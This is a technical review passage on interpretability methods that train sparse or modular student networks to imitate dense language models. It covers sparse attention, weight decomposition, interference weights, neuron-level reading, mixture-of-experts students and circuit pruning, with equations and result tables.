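$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb E\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open edges in layer $\ell$. To enforce the ceiling, Draye and colleagues introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ and solve

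$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\, \min_\theta \Big[\sum_\ell \mathbb E\,|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Big].$$

The researchers alternate between adjusting the weights to lower the bracket and adjusting $\lambda$ to raise it. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $\lambda$ is $\mathrm{CE} - \tau$, so $\lambda$ rises while the loss is above the ceiling and falls while it is below. With a ceiling of 3.50 and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 3.60 raises $\lambda$ by 0.01, which gives good predictions more weight. A loss of 3.48 lowers $\lambda$ by 0.002, which gives closing gates more weight. The researchers therefore don't have to guess in advance how strongly to push gates closed. When the larger model's loss spiked about 100,000 steps into training, the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

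The ceiling controls only how well the copy predicts the text, so Draye and colleagues also add a distillation loss. They report that this loss keeps the copy's behaviour unchanged and makes training more stable. But it has no ceiling of its own, so the constraint does not guarantee that the copy's outputs closely match the teacher's.

### Nine heads instead of 61

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and the open model OLMo-7B. They trained all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for OLMo.

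| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss ceiling | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their ceilings. If we count only the pairs that attention allows, from each token to itself or an earlier one, each head has 2,080 edges in a 64-token text, and 0.22% of them is between four and five edges for the whole text.

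To find circuits, the researchers then ranked heads by how much the model's preference for the right answer fell when they replaced each head's activations with those from a corrupted prompt. They added heads to the circuit in rank order until it accounted for 90% of the preference. To copy a string of letters that had already appeared in the prompt, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the sparse version needed 9. In most of the sparse heads, each token attends to a single earlier token at a fixed distance, a well-known way for transformers to copy text.

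On the other tasks, which included choosing the right name and completing a range of years, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. Some drop in edges is expected, since the sparse GPT-2 has only about 1/450 of the original's edges. The drop in heads is better evidence of simpler circuits, because all 144 heads were still available.

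Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one concept influences another. To trace these influences, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that approximate a model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a full map of such influences took minutes instead of hours.

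### How much of the original survives

For the name and year tasks, Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 with those in its sparse copy. About 40–50% were the same. They do not state how many heads they compared, which makes this figure hard to interpret. Two random selections would overlap by about 6% if they took the top 9 of 144 heads in each network, but by 42% if they took the top 61.

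To compare attention edges, they counted the open edges in each sparse head and took the same number of the strongest edges from the original head. Over 300 texts, 5–10% of these edges matched, compared with a baseline of 2–5% when they paired heads at random. Most of the edges that stay open are therefore not the ones on which the original head put the most weight.

Part of this mismatch may be harmless. Many heads in GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers usually interpret as a way of doing nothing. The sparse copy has almost none of this attention from layer 5 onwards because it can close its gates instead. First-token edges would fill much of the original's list of strongest edges, reducing its overlap with the copy's list even where the two heads do the same useful work.

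Draye and colleagues say that differences between the two sets of circuits are "not a failure mode". They think dense models spread behaviour over too many parts, and they want training to reorganise it into simpler paths. This view makes sense for a developer who plans to replace the original with the sparse model, since researchers would then have studied the model that people rely on. The OLMo result suggests that the loss in performance could be small.

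The copy is weaker evidence about how the original model works. The nine copying heads show how a model that began as GPT-2 can copy letters after a week of further training, but GPT-2 itself may not rely on those nine. A researcher who assumed it did could repeat a mistake that is easy to make with DistilGPT2, which is to treat one head as essential when the teacher has several backups. The copy could also lose a rare behaviour during training without its average loss rising enough to matter.

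The shared starting point still helps with testing. Every head in the copy has a counterpart with the same number in the original, so a researcher can patch that head in both networks without training a bridge between them. If the two heads respond differently, the researcher can check saved versions of the copy to find when the head's role changed.

### Splitting each weight matrix in two

Sparse Weight Decomposition, which Yan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, tries to keep the function of each weight matrix while changing how researchers describe it. It approximates a dense matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. For an input $h$,

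$$hAB = \sum_i (h\cdot A_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}.$$

Each term in the sum is a unit that researchers can study or switch off separately. Column $i$ of $A$ determines what the unit reads, and row $i$ of $B$ determines what it writes. Suppose a unit reads channel 1 with weight 1 and channel 3 with weight −0.5, and writes to outputs 2 and 4 with weights 2 and 1. If both input channels have the value 2, the unit's activation is $2 - 1 = 1$, and it adds 2 to output 2 and 1 to output 4. The unit has only four edges, but a sum of many such units can approximate a matrix with no zeros.

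Yan and colleagues choose the two matrices to minimise

$$\mathbb E_h\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries and $K$ is the total allowed. The average is over activations that the model produces on real text, so the approximation is most accurate for the inputs the matrix usually receives. Finding the best solution is computationally infeasible, so the researchers alternate between improving $A$ and improving $B$.

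The researchers first replaced a single matrix, the one that produces the output of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, and allowed the replacement half as many nonzero entries as the original. A few thousand tokens were enough to bring the increase in loss close to zero, while methods that train a replacement, such as transcoders, needed about a million tokens. The researchers then compared circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. On all four tasks, the circuits from Sparse Weight Decomposition needed fewer edges to preserve the behaviour when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, and fewer edges to destroy it when the circuit was mean-ablated instead. The advantage also appeared in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, again with one matrix replaced in each.

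These units are only moderately sparse. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues obtained 9,208 units from the twelve matrices of this type in GPT-2, or about 767 per matrix. If the single-matrix test used a similar number, each unit had about 1,540 edges on average, compared with 3,840 for a fully dense unit. That many edges would be hard for a person to read, though a circuit might need only a few of the units.

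A matrix can also be split exactly. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, reproduces $W$ with no error, but nearly every unit then connects to nearly every input and output. When Yan and colleagues extracted circuits from this exact version, they needed more edges than with sparse factors, so smaller circuits seem to require some error.

Small errors add up when the researchers replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2. With about 68% fewer nonzero weights, the loss was 3.90, and adjusting only the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition and adjustment together. The decomposition therefore saves a lot of training for anyone who already has a dense model. We can infer less from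 this comparison about the much sparser models of Gao and colleagues.

The adjustment step also weakens the link to the original. It minimises the ordinary loss instead of a distillation loss, so the figure of 3.44 does not measure how closely the new model matches GPT-2. Likewise, the circuit scores measure how faithful each circuit is to the replacement it came from, not how closely that replacement matches GPT-2.

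Yan and colleagues ran one small experiment that tested a unit in the original network. They used the unit's input direction to edit GPT-2's dense matrix so that GPT-2 would favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The gap between the two scores grew by 0.216, and predictions on seven unrelated prompts barely changed. The edit had fewer side effects than edits based on a random unit. This suggests that the unit had picked out a direction that matters in the teacher, though the researchers chose the edit's output direction themselves instead of taking it from the unit.

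Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the units are not unique. A different text sample, starting point or sparsity level can give different units for the same matrix. Closeness to the original weights is also a poor guide to the loss. Fitting the factors to the weights alone, without any text, brought the product closer to $W$ (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415 at 75% sparsity) but raised the loss more.

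### Removing interference weights

Another approach keeps the teacher's computation fixed and deletes the connections that do nothing useful. In the three-feature example of superposition, $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. If one neuron writes $f_1$ to the residual stream and a later neuron reads $f_2$, the first lowers the second's input, even if the two features are unrelated. Researchers call such an indirect connection a virtual weight because the network does not store it. Virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights.

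In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic studied interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They also added the transcoder's error back in, so the expanded model computed exactly the same function as the original.

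Its largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output goes to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight exists because thousands of tokens have to share 256 residual channels.

The researchers measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output distribution changes when they remove the weight, as a KL divergence. For a weight $w$ that feeds one output score, it is

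$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation at the weight's source and $p$ is the probability of the output token. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much. This is how a large weight such as the one to "utions" can have almost no effect. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

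Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The model stayed close to the original, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% hurt performance badly.

A better way of choosing weights would probably not help much, because 47.6% of the virtual weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the model is still dense when they describe it in terms of these tokens and features, and that progress depends on finding a better set of units. They do find that the most helpful weights, about 2.4% of them, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but measuring every weight's helpfulness takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model.

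Effectiveness is the better criterion for explaining a teacher. A harmful weight with a real effect on the output helps cause the teacher's mistakes, so deleting it would make the student a better language model but a less accurate copy of the teacher.

### Reading the teacher neuron by neuron

Training a second model to untangle a dense one may be unnecessary if the dense model's neurons are already readable. Cammarata makes this argument most forcefully, and he thinks researchers misread the evidence that dense models are tangled. In a well-known circuit in an image model, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata, who helped discover that circuit, now says no later neuron reads the combination back out.

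He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless we know the history. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages can't settle the matter alone because, as he says, they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

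Predicting what a neuron will do is a stricter test. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then gave these to another model, which could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

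Shone and Dunlap answer two further objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In their second article, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

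The most relevant evidence here comes from Arora and colleagues, who built circuits from the activations of individual MLP neurons. Earlier studies had often used the MLP's output, after its second weight matrix had mixed the neurons together. The circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with RelP, which treats the model as linear around each input and needs a single backward pass. They tested the circuits on the unmodified model, so the linear approximation affected only which neurons they chose.

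Their subject-verb agreement circuits also passed the reverse test, in which removing only the circuit almost completely destroyed the behaviour. The circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and they had no reconstruction error. In another task, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons.

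Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, researchers can read each neuron and still find interference weights, or spurious connections, between neurons, because all those connections pass through the crowded residual stream.

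The size of the task is also in dispute. When Tigges and colleagues switched off weak expert neurons, they left untouched one expert that runs on every token. inneratom-ai counted that expert too and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the prompts researchers use are important. People took up mechanistic interpretability partly to find unexpected and harmful behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text is little evidence of how a model behaves in such cases.

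When researchers can already elicit a behaviour, it makes sense to try the teacher's own neurons first, because this takes little compute and there is no student whose match to the teacher must be checked. The main reason left for building a replacement is the number of connections in the teacher. In the tiny Anthropic model, tens of millions of connections were helpful even after the researchers had replaced the neurons with more readable features. A sparse student would have far fewer to read, but every method that has removed most of the connections has either changed the computation or not yet been shown to preserve it.

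## Training a student made of modules

A modular student can keep many of its connections, as long as few run between modules. A researcher who wants to know how the student closes a quoted string could then study the modules involved and ignore the rest. Such a student can be built by giving each layer many experts and a router that switches on a few for each token, or by penalising connections between groups of neurons during training until the groups are nearly separate. All the methods below that imitate a dense teacher use routers.

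### Sorting the teacher's neurons into experts

*MoEBERT* (2022), which adapts the trained language model BERT into a mixture of experts, uses the standard formula for such a layer:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal T(x)} p_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

$E_i$ is an expert, $p_i$ is the weight the router gives it, and $\mathcal T(x)$ is the set of $K$ experts with the largest weights for the input $x$. If $K = 2$ and four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the layer outputs $0.5E_1 + 0.3E_2$ and the other two experts don't run.

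The simplest way to get experts is to take them from the teacher. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divided the MLP neurons of T5, a family of language models, into groups and treated each group as an expert. T5's neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, and most do so at any given time. In a version of T5 with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. If neurons that fire together are in the same group, the model can skip most groups with little loss in performance.

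To find these groups, Zhang and colleagues scored each pair of neurons by

$$\text{co-activation}(n,m) = \sum_{x} h_n(x)\,h_m(x),$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and the sum covers the inputs on which both neurons fire. A graph-partitioning algorithm then split each MLP into groups of 32 neurons with high scores inside each group. This gave 128 experts for an MLP with 4,096 neurons. Finally, they trained a small router for each MLP to predict the total activation of each expert, so that the model could run only the experts with the highest predictions. The experts keep the teacher's weights, and the layer simply adds up their outputs. If all of them run, the result is exactly the teacher's.

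The table gives the 700-million-parameter model's accuracy with 20% of its MLP neurons running. The tasks are judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and reading comprehension. For "True activations", the researchers computed every neuron first and then picked the most active experts, which shows how well a perfect router would do.

| Grouping | How experts are chosen | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
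|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All run | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Co-activation | True activations | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Co-activation | Learned router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | True activations | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Learned router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that trained transformers contain functional partitions. But the results for random groups allow other explanations, because with true activations these groups lose only 1.3 points on reading comprehension, compared with 0.5 for the co-activation groups.

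Few enough neurons fire on any one input that almost any grouping lets the model cover the strongest ones. Grouping neurons that fire together helps mainly by making it easier for the router to predict which experts to run. The high accuracy is therefore better evidence that the teacher's activations are sparse than that its neurons form modules.

Modules that rarely run are the most promising for interpretability. In the smallest T5 model, some experts ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. The inputs that activated a rarely used expert resembled one another much more than they resembled other experts' inputs. The busiest experts' inputs showed no such pattern, so those experts are hard to label.

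The method depends on neurons whose outputs are often exactly zero. BERT's nonlinearity gives small nonzero values for negative inputs, so Zhang and colleagues first replaced it and trained the model for another 400 steps. This lowered sentiment accuracy only slightly, from 93.5 to 93.1, but it meant that the experts came from a slightly different teacher than the original BERT.

### Mixture of Decoders

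If the teacher's neurons have mixed roles, sorting them into groups won't separate those roles. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a new layer, called a Mixture of Decoders, to imitate each of the teacher's MLPs.

An ordinary MLP computes its neurons' activations $z$ and multiplies them by a second matrix, the decoder. The new layer also computes a dense set of activations, but it has $N$ decoders and uses only a few of them for each token:

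$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,W_n^\top z, \qquad z = \phi(E^\top x), \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}(G^\top x).$$

Here $E$ is the matrix of the neurons' incoming weights, $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, and $G$ is the router's matrix. Each decoder $W_n$ is an expert, and all but $K$ of the coefficients $a_n$ are zero.

Storing every decoder separately would be impractical. For Llama 3.2 3B, with 86,015 experts, a single layer would need 2.16 trillion parameters. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build all the experts from one shared matrix $D$. Expert $n$ has a vector $c_n$ with one number for each output channel, and its decoder is $W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$, which is $D$ with each column rescaled. If $C$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors $c_n$, the whole layer reduces to

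$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = (C^\top a) \odot (D^\top z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

For example, suppose a layer has two output channels, one that raises the score of a double quote and one that raises the score of a single quote. At the end of a string, the shared part $D^\top z$ is $(2, 2)$. An expert for double-quoted strings scales this by $c_1 = (1, -1)$ to give $(2, -2)$, and an expert for single-quoted strings scales it by $c_2 = (-1, 1)$ to give $(-2, 2)$. If the router gives the experts coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined scaling is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the output is $(1, -1)$, which favours the double quote.

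This design lets a few experts reproduce a complicated output. In a transcoder, the usual sparse replacement for an MLP, each active feature adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so with 32 active features the output for a token is a combination of 32 vectors. A single expert in a Mixture of Decoders can produce outputs in as many independent directions as $D$ can, provided that none of its scaling factors is zero. Oldfield and colleagues also tried experts restricted to fewer directions, which were less accurate but still better than transcoders.

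### How well it reproduces the teacher

The researchers froze the teacher and trained each replacement layer on 480 million tokens of web text to minimise

$$\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{MxD}(x)\|^2}{\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)\|}\right].$$

This loss compares the layer's output with that of the original MLP, and the teacher's final predictions play no part in it. The number of experts was chosen to give each layer about as many parameters as a transcoder:

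| Teacher | Experts in the layer | Parameters in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 21,490 | 37.7 million |
| Pythia 410M | 28,658 | 67.1 million |
| Pythia 1.4B | 57,330 | 268.4 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86,015 | 604 million |

An MLP in GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights, so its replacement is eight times as large.

Oldfield and colleagues then put the trained layers into the teacher and measured its next-token loss. With any given number of active units, the loss was lower with a Mixture of Decoders than with a transcoder or a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output. With the fewest active units, the Mixture of Decoders had a reconstruction error up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's. In another test, GPT-2 and Pythia 410M continued 512 snippets of text with and without a replacement layer. The continuations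 matched the original model's far more often with a Mixture of Decoders than with the alternatives.

These are good results for replacing one layer. Replacing every MLP at once would be harder because small errors can add up across layers, as they did when Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices.

Comparing the methods by number of active units also favours the Mixture of Decoders. With 32 active units, a transcoder gives a researcher 32 neurons to examine, each with a fixed output vector, whereas each active expert in the GPT-2 replacement uses all 3,072 neurons in $z$, and its output changes direction as $z$ changes. Labelling the experts explains how the layer rescales $D^\top z$, but not $D^\top z$ itself, which is the output of a dense MLP. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from leaving this part dense.

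### Do the experts have recognisable jobs?

In one test, Oldfield and colleagues used layers with 32 active experts and searched for single experts whose router scores predicted a known property of a text, such as its news category or programming language. Across 24 such properties, the best experts did about as well as the best transcoder features. On ten properties of people named in the text, such as their occupation, the best experts did slightly worse on average.

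The second test was steering. For each of the first 100 experts, the researchers multiplied the expert's contribution by 100 and added it to the layer's output. They then had the model continue "Let's talk about" ten times. Two other language models rated how fluent the ten continuations were and how strongly they shared a theme or pattern. The experts again scored about as well as transcoder features.

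The first test examines when an expert runs, and the second examines what it does to the output. Neither checks whether the two match, because the judges rated whether the continuations had any common theme without knowing what the expert responded to. So an expert could run on sports news but push the model towards writing about dates. A stricter test would describe each expert from the inputs that activate it, predict its effect on the output, and check the prediction.

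### What routing does without a teacher

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model called MoE-X to predict the next token. They used no teacher, although they started the chess-playing versions from the weights of a dense model. MoE-X also makes the activations inside each expert sparse by using a nonlinearity that outputs zero for negative inputs and routing tokens to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

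Counting the active neurons in every expert would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates them. It treats an expert's incoming weights as random draws from normal distributions. The input to each neuron then also has a normal distribution, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the expected number of active neurons is

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

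where $m$ is the number of neurons in the expert and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, the estimate is 1,024 if $\mu/\sigma = 0$ and about 325 if $\mu/\sigma = -1$. The router would prefer the second expert.

Chess is a convenient test because researchers know the true state of the board. Yang and colleagues measured how well they could reconstruct it from the neurons' activations:

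| Model | Validation loss | Board reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar to GPT-2 | 0.213 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.734 |
| The same, with MoE-X's nonlinearity | n/a | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.840 |

Most of MoE-X's advantage over the ordinary mixture of experts comes from the nonlinearity, and its router adds little. Routing doesn't guarantee an improvement over a dense model. Monet and PEER, two designs with many small experts, scored between 0.426 and 0.528, below the dense model.

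These scores describe neurons, so they don't measure whether each expert has a distinct function. Part of the improvement may come from the router simply sorting the inputs, an effect that inneratom-ai found in other mixture-of-experts models.

### Penalising connections between groups

The second way to build modules is to assign neurons to groups and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. With $g(i)$ the group of neuron $i$, the share of absolute weight inside groups is

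$$Q = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\,\mathbf 1[g(i) = g(j)]}{\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|},$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Training a modular student would then mean minimising

$$\mathcal L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) + \lambda\,(1 - Q).$$

The studies below used no teacher and added their penalties to an ordinary training loss. They show how such penalties affect a network, but not whether a student trained with one would match its teacher.

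Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, does not fix the groups in advance. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, in its simplest form by

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$. A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1. Gradient descent changes the weights but can't move the neurons, so the procedure occasionally swaps two neurons when this would shorten the connections. Neurons that work together tend to end up close to one another.

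Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this training method makes circuits easier to find in small classifiers of handwritten digits. To find a circuit for detecting closed loops, Nainani ran each network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value on an 8, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effects formed the circuit. Nainani reports that circuits in networks trained with Brain-Inspired Modular Training were better, sparser and faster to find than those from four alternatives, including a plain penalty on the size of the weights. But a neuron could separate 8s from 3s without detecting loops, for example by responding to ink on the left side of the image.

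Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar distance penalty to reinforcement learning networks. They distinguish structural modularity, where groups of neurons are densely connected internally but have few connections between them, from functional modularity, where the groups do different jobs. They report that sparse, local weights led to functional modules, which they found with a community detection algorithm.

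Structural modularity can also arise from sparsity alone. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that pruning, which removes weak weights, made networks trained on random data easier to divide into clusters. However, the pruned networks were no easier to divide than random networks with the same distribution of weights. A weight-sparse student may therefore look modular for reasons unrelated to its teacher. On real data, by contrast, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) found in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that trained networks were often easier to divide than randomly initialised ones, and that they could increase this further during training with little loss of accuracy.

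### Ninety per cent inside the blocks

A small example shows why structure does not determine function. A layer connects six neurons to six others, and each set of six is split into two groups of three. Block A connects the first groups, and block B connects the second groups. The 18 weights inside the blocks each have absolute value 1, and the 18 weights outside them each have absolute value 1/9. The total absolute weight is 20, of which 18 lies inside the blocks, so $Q = 0.9$.

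Squaring the weights first, which gives large weights more importance, raises the figure to 98.8%. Neither figure accounts for activations. A weight of 1/9 multiplying an activation of 9 has as much effect as a weight of 1 multiplying an activation of 1, so the connections between blocks could still matter a great deal.

Even if those connections carried no information, the blocks might not have separate functions. Suppose the network closes quotes and brackets. Block A could handle quotes and block B brackets, each block could do part of both tasks, or each could do both on its own. A network with any of these arrangements could have $Q = 0.9$.

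Ablation can tell them apart. The researcher mean-ablates one block and measures both abilities, then does the same with the other block. The results might be:

| Arrangement | Quotes, brackets without A | Quotes, brackets without B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 50%, 95% | 95%, 50% |
| Shared jobs | 72%, 72% | 72%, 72% |
| Two full copies | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% |

Only the first row supports the claim that the blocks have distinct abilities. Removing A must hurt performance on quotes but not on brackets, and removing B must do the reverse. If only the first result held, quotes might just be the harder task, which any damage would affect. The researcher should also remove random groups of the same size for comparison, and run each block alone to check that it can do its task.

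### Modular networks without specialised modules

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) have come closest to running this test. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, they reported that penalizing connections between clusters gave an image classifier separate, smaller circuits for different classes. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations were wrong and that the techniques had not scaled well.

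*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to language models. Again there was no teacher, though some networks were already trained when the researchers began to make them modular. In Pythia-70M, two passes over the data with the penalty raised the share of weight inside four clusters from 0.24, about what chance would give, to 0.97.

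The first version of this paper also reported an ablation test on a language model. The researchers kept one of four modules running, switched off the other three, and checked whether the model still gave its original correct answer. No single module was enough for about 30% of inputs in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. This doesn't show that the modules specialised, because for many inputs, according to the appendix, any one of three modules was enough. Those modules may be interchangeable, like the two full copies in the example, or the model may have barely needed this layer for those inputs.

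According to the revised abstract, reproduced by the research training programme MATS, the modular models do not show more task specialisation, but they do form smaller circuits. In the first version, circuits for recognising classes of images had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. A penalty like the one used to train the modular models could therefore still help researchers who want a student with smaller circuits to analyse, even if they cannot treat each module as a separate ability.

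### Mixed modules and borrowed boundaries

A module with a distinct ability may still be hard to understand. Suppose a router sends every token inside a quoted string to one expert. Some of the expert's neurons might track the type of quote, while others track the language of the text or the length of the line. The label "runs inside strings" would accurately describe when the expert runs, and removing the expert would damage string handling, but the label would leave out several unrelated computations. In the chess models, almost every neuron in an active expert was nonzero until Yang and colleagues changed the nonlinearity. A researcher would still have to find circuits inside such an expert, and weight sparsity could make that easier.

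The boundaries between modules may also exist only in the student. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 neurons per expert after pilot experiments that balanced accuracy against routing overhead, and the GPT-2 replacement has 21,490 experts to match a transcoder's size, so neither number is a finding about the teacher.

Training choices can also change how a student divides computation among its modules. By default, a Mixture of Decoders develops one shared expert that applies a common transformation to every token. When Oldfield and colleagues randomly varied the number of active experts during training, this shared expert largely disappeared, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. Two students can therefore imitate the same MLP about equally well but divide its computation differently. A researcher could train several students with different random seeds and numbers of experts,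 and place more trust in divisions that recur. But a division could recur because the students share an architecture, even if the teacher has no such division.

Training clearly created the boundaries between modules in Pythia-70M, since its weights showed almost no division into four clusters beforehand. This doesn't prove that its computation changed. In a small transformer that Golechha and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the embeddings had much the same mathematical structure as in an ordinary network, which suggests that both used the same algorithm. A dense teacher could also have functional modules that its weights don't reveal, such as neurons scattered across a layer that always work together.

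The boundaries between a student's modules are easier to check when the modules are made of the teacher's own neurons. Each expert in MoEfication is a group of these neurons, so a researcher can remove the same group from the original model and see which abilities get worse. A Mixture of Decoders layer learns new neurons as well as new decoders, so its experts don't correspond to groups of neurons in the teacher. Comparing them with the teacher requires matched interventions in both networks.

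## Extracting a circuit and checking it against the student

Even a very sparse student can have millions of connections, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore choose one narrow behaviour, such as closing a quoted string, and look for the smallest part of the student that can still produce it. They don't need the teacher to test whether this circuit reflects how the student produces the behaviour, so experiments on sparse networks trained without a teacher are just as relevant here.

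### A switch on every node

Gao and colleagues find circuits by pruning. They leave the student's weights alone and learn which nodes to keep running. Each node $i$ gets a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. If $a_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar a_i$ is its average over the pretraining text, the pruned network uses

$$m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar a_i.$$

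This is mean ablation, applied to every node outside the circuit. The same masks apply to every token of every prompt.

To learn the masks, the researchers give each node a number $\theta_i$ between −1 and 1 and set $m_i = 1$ whenever $\theta_i$ is positive. They then minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task's prompts and $c$ is a price for each node in the circuit. Gradient descent can't do this directly. The mask is a step function of $\theta_i$, and a step function is flat everywhere except at the step, so its gradient is zero. The researchers use the real step to compute the output, but when they compute gradients they substitute the slope of a smooth curve:

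$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\sigma'\!\left(\frac{\theta_i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ controls how gradual the curve is.

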